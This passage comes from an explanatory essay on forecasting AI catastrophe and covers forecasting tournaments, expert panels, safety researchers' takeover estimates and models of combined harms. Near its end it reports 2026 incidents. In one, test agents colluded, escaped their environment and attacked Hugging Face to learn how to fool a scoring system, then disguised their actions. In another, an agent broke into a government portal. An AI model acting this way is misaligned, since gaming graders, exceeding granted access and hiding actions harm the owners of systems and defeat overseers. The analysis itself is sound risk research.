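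Even a fair list of failures would leave some room for doubt. Suppose someone had a random sample of ten predictions of disaster, all of them wrong. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next one comes true:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%

With 30 failed predictions, the estimate falls to about 3%. The rule initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely. It also assumes that the cases are independent and comparable, which famines, computer bugs and AI are not. Still, it shows that a short run of failed predictions can't make a danger negligible. Even a 3% chance of a country's government collapsing would justify a good deal of preparation.

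The failures are more useful for showing which arguments to distrust. Ehrlich and DiIulio both assumed that a rising trend would continue, without allowing for new crops or for whatever made teenagers less violent. The Yugoslavia analysts looked at institutions that had already stopped working. Two failures and one success can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking anyone who predicts that AI will cause mass disorder by a certain year which institutions would have to fail first, and whether any of them are failing now.

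## What do forecasters say about AI catastrophe, and how accurate have they been?

The largest forecasting tournament on global disasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. AI experts in the tournament put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as skilled general forecasters did, and four months of argument barely changed the gap. Some of the short-range forecasts have since come due, and in those both groups underestimated AI progress.

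### Who took part and what they predicted

The tournament had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. They were either superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or catastrophic risk in general. Hadshar's text gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. The expert forecasts in the table below come only from the experts who specialised in AI, of whom there were about 30.

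Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the two types. In the last, each team read another team's arguments before its members settled on final forecasts.

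A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of all humans die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Riots, coups and failed states count as neither unless they kill hundreds of millions of people. These are the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
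| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters and experts gave different chances of extinction mainly because they disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. A smaller part of the gap comes from whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. Many superforecasters doubted that an AI could do this, pointing out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

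Superforecasters also put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. This could reflect a belief that too little is spent on the danger from AI, even if it is unlikely.

### Why four months of argument changed few minds

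The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments, but hardly anyone was persuaded. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, because people who share what they know should come closer to agreeing. They think participants instead looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and could do so safely because nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

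Two findings support this. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first also has a more innocent explanation, since people who think AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same pattern of forecasts.

Several participants blame the format. In comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details. Participants knew most of their team-mates only by anonymous usernames. Fewer people were left to argue with after 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

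The experts may also have been unusually worried already. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the world's most serious risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A different sample of AI experts might have given a lower figure than 3%. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. A survey taken at a single time can't show which is true.

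The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller, more intensive project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

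The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics also thought AI could be dangerous, but they expected dangerous AI to arrive later or to do its damage more slowly.

### What they got right and wrong by 2025

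By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. AI had improved faster than either group expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to results that then occurred:

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
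| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave the four results a probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the answers together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

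Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected more change in green technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the real price was $7.50. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect quick progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress quickly.

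Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The medians may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to the opinion of any one member, even a famous one.

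### What the errors say about the risk of catastrophe

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about risk by 2100. This suggests that any mistakes superforecasters made about AI progress don't mean they are also wrong about AI risk. The evidence is limited, though, because participants' scores were close together and only some of the questions concerned AI, so the study could have missed a real link.

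It is better to judge the superforecasters' estimate by separating whether very capable AI arrives from what happens if it does. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
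|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The first row differs from the main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate once they assumed AGI. The benchmark results suggest that they should move in that direction, and perhaps further, because AGI by 2030 would leave less time to prepare than AGI by 2070. But even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI would still have estimated 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. Most of the disagreement is about how AI would behave and whether people could control it, and exam scores provide very little evidence about either.

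### What a larger panel predicted in 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include many economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. The institute asked participants about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts of catastrophe for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity, over 800 million people, within five years.

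| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share of the risk was about 30%.

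Which row matters more depends on how quickly AI is improving, and this panel also seems to have underestimated that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR reported a model that could do this for 3.1-hour tasks.

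In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. At a constant yearly rate, that implies less than a 10% chance by late 2026. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. That result is hard to fit into a scenario in which AI is only a capable assistant, so the panel's figures for rapid progress deserve more attention than those for slow progress.

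The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who had been less worried than the experts in 2022, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance that it would come by 2035. For experts, that implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, or about 4% a year. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

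Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, so this forecast could come true without any breakdown of order. The institute's published highlights include no forecast of riots or of a government losing control, the events that people who predict lawlessness have in mind.

Cybercrime is easier to measure. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. These forecasts may be too low, because losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 and will reach about $84 billion in 2031 if they keep doubling every three years. That trend covers only three years, but extending trends worked well in the 2022 tournament.

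The forecast for democracy differs most from the historical record. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

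For comparison, the Political Instability Task Force's rate for rich democracies was about 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more crises of any kind among eight countries by 2040 is about 2%, if the countries' risks are independent. India isn't rich, and several democracies could decline together, so the true base rate is probably higher. But the United States would have to fall a long way, because it scored 7.85 out of 10 in the company's index for 2024, and a country counts as authoritarian only at 4 or below. An expert who says 25% must believe that AI would make surveillance and repression far easier than they have been.

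The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. Most newspaper readers would probably have said the forecast had come true, so whether a forecast is judged correct can depend heavily on the exact wording of its resolution criteria.

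Another large survey of experts seems far gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that 272 experts considered each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyber-offence, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If the 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 71%. The risks overlap a great deal, but they also include environmental harm and inequality, so the experts probably counted outcomes far less severe than 800 million deaths as catastrophic.

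### The higher numbers from AI safety researchers

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher probabilities, often with closer deadlines. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at above 10%. He published the estimate while supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned from the company in protest. Hubinger said that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026), so he is mostly worried about systems that don't exist yet.

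In November, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and that people are powerless to stop them. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he also saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within that year if nobody slows down. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. In 2023 Christiano had estimated a 22% chance of a takeover at any time, so he now seems to expect a large part of that risk very soon.

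In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and he says researchers won't settle their main disagreements in time to change course.

Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment prevents normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, misattributes those words to Christiano, but Wennerberg had quoted them as Shlegeris's five days earlier.

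| Who made the forecast | Event | Forecast | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | November 2027 |
| Shlegeris | AI misalignment prevents normal life | About 20% | November 2027 |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | September 2036, if anyone is alive |
| Irving | AI kills all humans | About 50% | No deadline |
| Expert panel | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion (slow) or $31 billion (rapid) | 2027 |
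| Expert panel | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) | End of 2030 |
| Expert panel | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | End of 2050, or when it happens |

If life is still normal in November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against Shlegeris's forecast, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. A sceptic's forecast of 0.1% would have made that outcome only 1.25 times as likely as his did. The evidence would be stronger if he repeated the forecast every year and was wrong each time. If the chance really were 20% each year, ten quiet years in a row would have only an 11% chance of happening.

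Hubinger and the panel disagree by more than the difference between their percentages. If Hubinger's 10% chance within ten years is spread evenly, it comes to about 4% by the end of 2030. The panel's median expert gave 1% by then in the rapid scenario, for an event that nine-tenths of humanity might survive. Hubinger may expect most of the danger after 2030, which would narrow the gap. He also sees AI systems before the public does, though people who choose a career in AI safety were probably already worried about AI.

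Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks these researchers should stop publishing numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argues that the public mistakes a senior scientist's percentage for an expert measurement, although no data support it and no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the related point that "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty inside a laboratory, but passengers would refuse to board a plane if its maker gave that figure as the risk of a crash.

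Gold is right that the number adds no evidence to the argument behind it, but neither does an estimate close to zero. Describing the risk in words is no safer, because "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another. Hubinger's post would have been more useful if it had included the steps that led him to 10%, so that other people could say which step they reject.

### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

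Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. They could make many forecasts, see which ones failed, and adjust, which nobody can do with human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback among the reasons forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, along with the difficulty of finding short-term events that help predict long-term ones.

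Good forecasts of rare events are also very hard to tell from bad ones. Suppose one person gives 0.38% to each of many independent disasters and another gives 3%. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the first person by 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. To favour the first person by 20 to 1, 113 disasters in a row would have to not happen. Superforecasters and experts gave these same two probabilities about AI, and there will be only one result by 2100.

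Forecasters of some other disasters can start from a count of past cases. Samotsvety (2024), a group with a strong record, estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people within a decade. They counted four such pandemics in the past century, or about 4% a year, which gives a 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, chance over a decade. Their combined forecast was 22%, and readers can compare it with the 34% and ask why it is lower. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so forecasts of one depend almost entirely on the inside view.

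People also find it hard to judge very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the format would probably affect them less, but the institute didn't test this. The difference between 0.0001% and 0.02% in the forecasts for 2030 may partly reflect how people turn "almost certainly not" into a number.

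The organisers needed to reward good long-range forecasts without waiting until 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will say. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The best fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting each other, and many of them already knew how the others thought. The method can identify people who understand the range of opinion, but if most participants are wrong in the same way, it rewards those who predict the shared mistake.

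More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be another sign that superforecasters underestimate AI progress. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative, because both groups gave it less than a 1% chance and both will look right if it doesn't happen.

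## Is AI too different for history to be a guide?

Historical rates are a good guide only if the future works much as the past did. In most past disasters, help came from places that were still functioning, and nobody could start a riot or a coup alone. Some researchers think AI will change conditions like these, which would make even a carefully chosen base rate too low. Others think people and institutions will slow AI's effects, as they did with electricity. The AI incidents of 2026 support parts of both arguments, but none tested public order.

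### Why past rates might be too low

Most past disasters were local, like a flood that damages Louisiana but not Ohio. But millions of organisations run the same software, so one mistake can affect all of them at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days, but no mass disorder followed.

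Organisations that rely on the same few AI models could have a similar problem, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. As with any shared shock, a country's own base rate wouldn't reveal this danger.

Attackers could also start to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. When developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then try to exploit that flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Suppose half of the websites still at risk install it every four days. If attackers need eight days to prepare, a quarter of the sites are still exposed when the attacks begin, but if AI cuts the preparation to one day, 84% are. Defenders can use AI to write fixes faster, but somebody still has to test and install them on each system.

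Past breakdowns also depended on finding enough willing people. A coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a criminal gang can recruit only so many skilled hackers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, don't need recruiting, and a company can start thousands of them in an afternoon. They may also do damage that nobody intended. The datasets on coups and riots contain no cases involving such agents.

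### How separate harms could combine

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how several harms from AI could make each other worse. Bales is a philosopher at Oxford, and his model starts from assumptions that many sceptics would accept. No single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. But AI keeps improving and becomes central to the economy, the armed forces and research. He then argues for three claims:

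- **HARMS:** AI causes several different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons.
- **INTERACTION:** Together, these harms are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** The combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

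Bales's argument depends mostly on the second claim. He looks for a general mechanism to support it, rather than relying on particular pairs of harms, such as hackers stealing the instructions for a weapon that AI helped to design. He suggests that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the political system, an argument he takes partly from Turchin. Constant emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people, who can pay for private hospitals and gated homes, might see little reason to act. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is going wrong.

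For example, an agency that can handle ten serious incidents a month could be exhausted by several problems at once. If it faces four cyberattacks, four industrial accidents and four disinformation campaigns a month, it can cope with any two of these problems, but all three together make 12 incidents. It then falls behind by two every month and has 24 unresolved after a year.

Bales sees three ways such a crisis could become an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control of society. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in charge any more. Or an AI takeover that would fail against a healthy society could succeed against a weakened one. This last path links disorder to extinction, which the scenarios by Hobbhahn and Barak do not.

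Bales argues only that the model is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as by improving cyber defence. He doesn't estimate how strong the interactions would be, so readers can't tell from the model whether a crisis is likely.

In the 168 crises that Hoyer and colleagues studied, consequences such as civil war and epidemics were uncorrelated. This is some evidence that they don't feed each other, since harms that do should tend to occur together. But the database contains only periods of serious trouble, so a society without a civil war had to have some other severe problem to be included. That would make the problems look less connected than they are.

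One harm can also reduce others. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully, which could prevent other harms.

### Why institutions might slow AI down

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that history is still a useful guide. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. They argue that better AI affects society only after companies turn it into products and people change how they work to use them. AI itself can improve very quickly, but with past technologies the later steps have usually taken decades.

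Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise workers. Counting users makes generative AI's spread look much faster than electricity's. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most used it only occasionally, and it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

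Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals and regulators cautious. Institutions can also add safeguards after something goes wrong. Automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, and regulators then introduced rules to pause trading when prices fall too fast.

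If they are right, AI is unlikely to destroy most jobs in a single year, and governments will have time to respond. The historical link between technology and unrest would then remain a reasonable guide.

However, their argument is much stronger for beneficial uses of AI than for attacks. A hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a hacker can use the newest model on the day it comes out.

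Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

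They also expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from criminals. They call resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence. For instance, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for an AI attack, an ordinary software fault or a storm.

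That makes resilience worth investing in whichever side is right. Slow institutional change would protect workers from sudden job losses, but it would probably also delay these defences, which could leave hospitals and power companies exposed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They expected the automatic scoring system to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly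 to learn how to fool the system. As far as METR knows, the system never made that check.

OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test environment, and the company's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

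The attack did little direct harm and had no effect on public order. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models and data it offers the public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents also got into four accounts at four other services.

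METR's account is the most detailed by outsiders, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long records to read and gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the exact figures may be slightly wrong.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise a serious attack without anyone asking them to. The agents were taking an internal test, which contradicts the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes before its maker releases it.

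The defence also gives the other side some support. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion, then to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked many of the requests, so it switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack, which is the kind of preparation Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

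### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, on 19 June, another OpenAI agent, whose task was to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It did so after failing to get private data from a national health institute, and it retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

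The portal's security failed, and so did the controls on an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive. Medicare kept working and public order didn't suffer.

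OpenAI and the Australian government both responded slowly. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address that collects security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. An attack spreading between agencies could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

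The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This is an example of a harm leading to better defences, as Bales said could happen, although the new law isn't due until 2027.

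### What the two break-ins tested

Neither event showed whether one flaw could bring down many systems at once. The agents in the July attack had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. According to Forlini, OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker, JFrog, which fixed it. If criminals had found it first, other organisations that use the program might have been at risk too.

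Neither break-in stopped an essential service. Nobody lost electricity, wages or police protection, and looting has sometimes followed such losses. The incidents therefore provide much evidence about computer security but almost none about how people would behave in an AI disaster.

### What near misses can show

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but didn't, because some protection held or because of luck. Near misses are useful when disasters are too rare to count. Engineers use them in a simple calculation:

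expected disasters a year = near misses a year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied reactors this way since 1979. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The commission later estimated that this and other faults at the plant had about a 0.6% chance of damaging the reactor core within a year. Engineers could make that estimate because they knew which pumps and valves would still have worked, and roughly how often each fails.

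Nobody has a similar list for AI. Suppose two break-ins as serious as the one at Hugging Face happen each year. If one in 1,000 of them spread far enough to shut down essential services across a country, we should expect such a disaster about once every 500 years, but if one in 20 did, about once every ten years. We can't tell from the events of 2026 which figure is closer to the truth, although we can see which protections to repair.

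Even the number of near misses is uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. If companies report twice as many incidents in 2027, their agents may be behaving worse, or the companies may be searching harder. Counting incidents per million runs, with the same search method every year, would help show which.

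### Reading too much into calm, or into a warning

People can easily mistake the absence of a disaster for proof of safety. The space shuttles completed 24 missions before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several of these flights, but managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. A seal failed on the 25th launch, and all seven crew members died.

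The period without an AI disaster is also very short. The two break-ins happened in June and July 2026, so by early December something worse had had less than six months to follow. If agents like these caused disasters at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of no disaster in half a year would be exp(−λ/2), which falls to 5% only when λ reaches about 6. The lack of a disaster since June is therefore good evidence against a rate of more than six a year, which hardly anyone predicted, but very weak evidence against a rate of one every ten years.

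However, a near miss does not necessarily mean that disaster is close. One of the three investigators called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which implies that the next one will do harm, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agents used a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they ran it in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents also had unusually large amounts of computing power, impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than public models. The attack does not by itself show that agents like these would disable a power grid.

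The most worrying part of the incident was that the agents tried to hide what they had done. In about 7% of the records it examined, METR found that an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring system, but similar methods could mislead human investigators. If future agents become good at this, companies may notice fewer incidents and therefore report fewer, which would look like progress.

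### What would count for each side

Some developments would help to settle the argument, provided that people agree in advance on how to measure them.

| What to watch | Would suggest that history is a poor guide | Would suggest that history is a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in widely used software | Attackers disable thousands of organisations before most can install a fix | Defenders contain several such flaws in a row while AI keeps improving |
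| Escapes by AI agents | Serious cases continue after companies say they have fixed the causes | Cases per million runs fall, and outside investigators confirm it |
| Essential services | One AI attack or error stops power or payments in several countries for days | Failures stay local and end within hours |
| Combined harms | One AI emergency delays the response to another | Each emergency leads to better defences before the next |
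| Jobs | Several large occupations lose most of their workers within two or three years | Losses spread over decades, with time to retrain |

For every major software flaw, it would be useful to measure how long attackers take to start using it after it becomes public, and how long it takes for nine out of ten affected systems to install the fix. If the first period shrinks faster than the second, past rates of digital disaster will become a steadily less reliable guide to future ones. A new record on a hacking test would be much less useful, because both sides now expect AI to keep improving.

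## How can one scenario be weighed from start to finish?

Suppose someone predicts that within five years an AI-assisted attack will cut power and card payments for a week across much of a rich democracy, and that mass disorder will follow. Nothing like this has happened, but some security experts take the danger seriously. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), the security policy expert Emerson Brooking says a "cyber 9/11" is much closer than it was a few years ago because AI lets more people find flaws and attack hundreds of targets at once.

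With plausible inputs, the chance for a single country ranges from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 27. A forecaster who works through the steps can at least see which guesses make the range so wide.

### Deciding what would count

The prediction doesn't say which democracy, how much of it, or how much disorder. Britain is a convenient country to choose, because its government publishes estimates of national risks. A forecaster could then write resolution criteria like these:

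- **Place and time:** The attack begins in Great Britain between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031.
- **Area:** At least a third of the population, about 22 million people, lose mains power.
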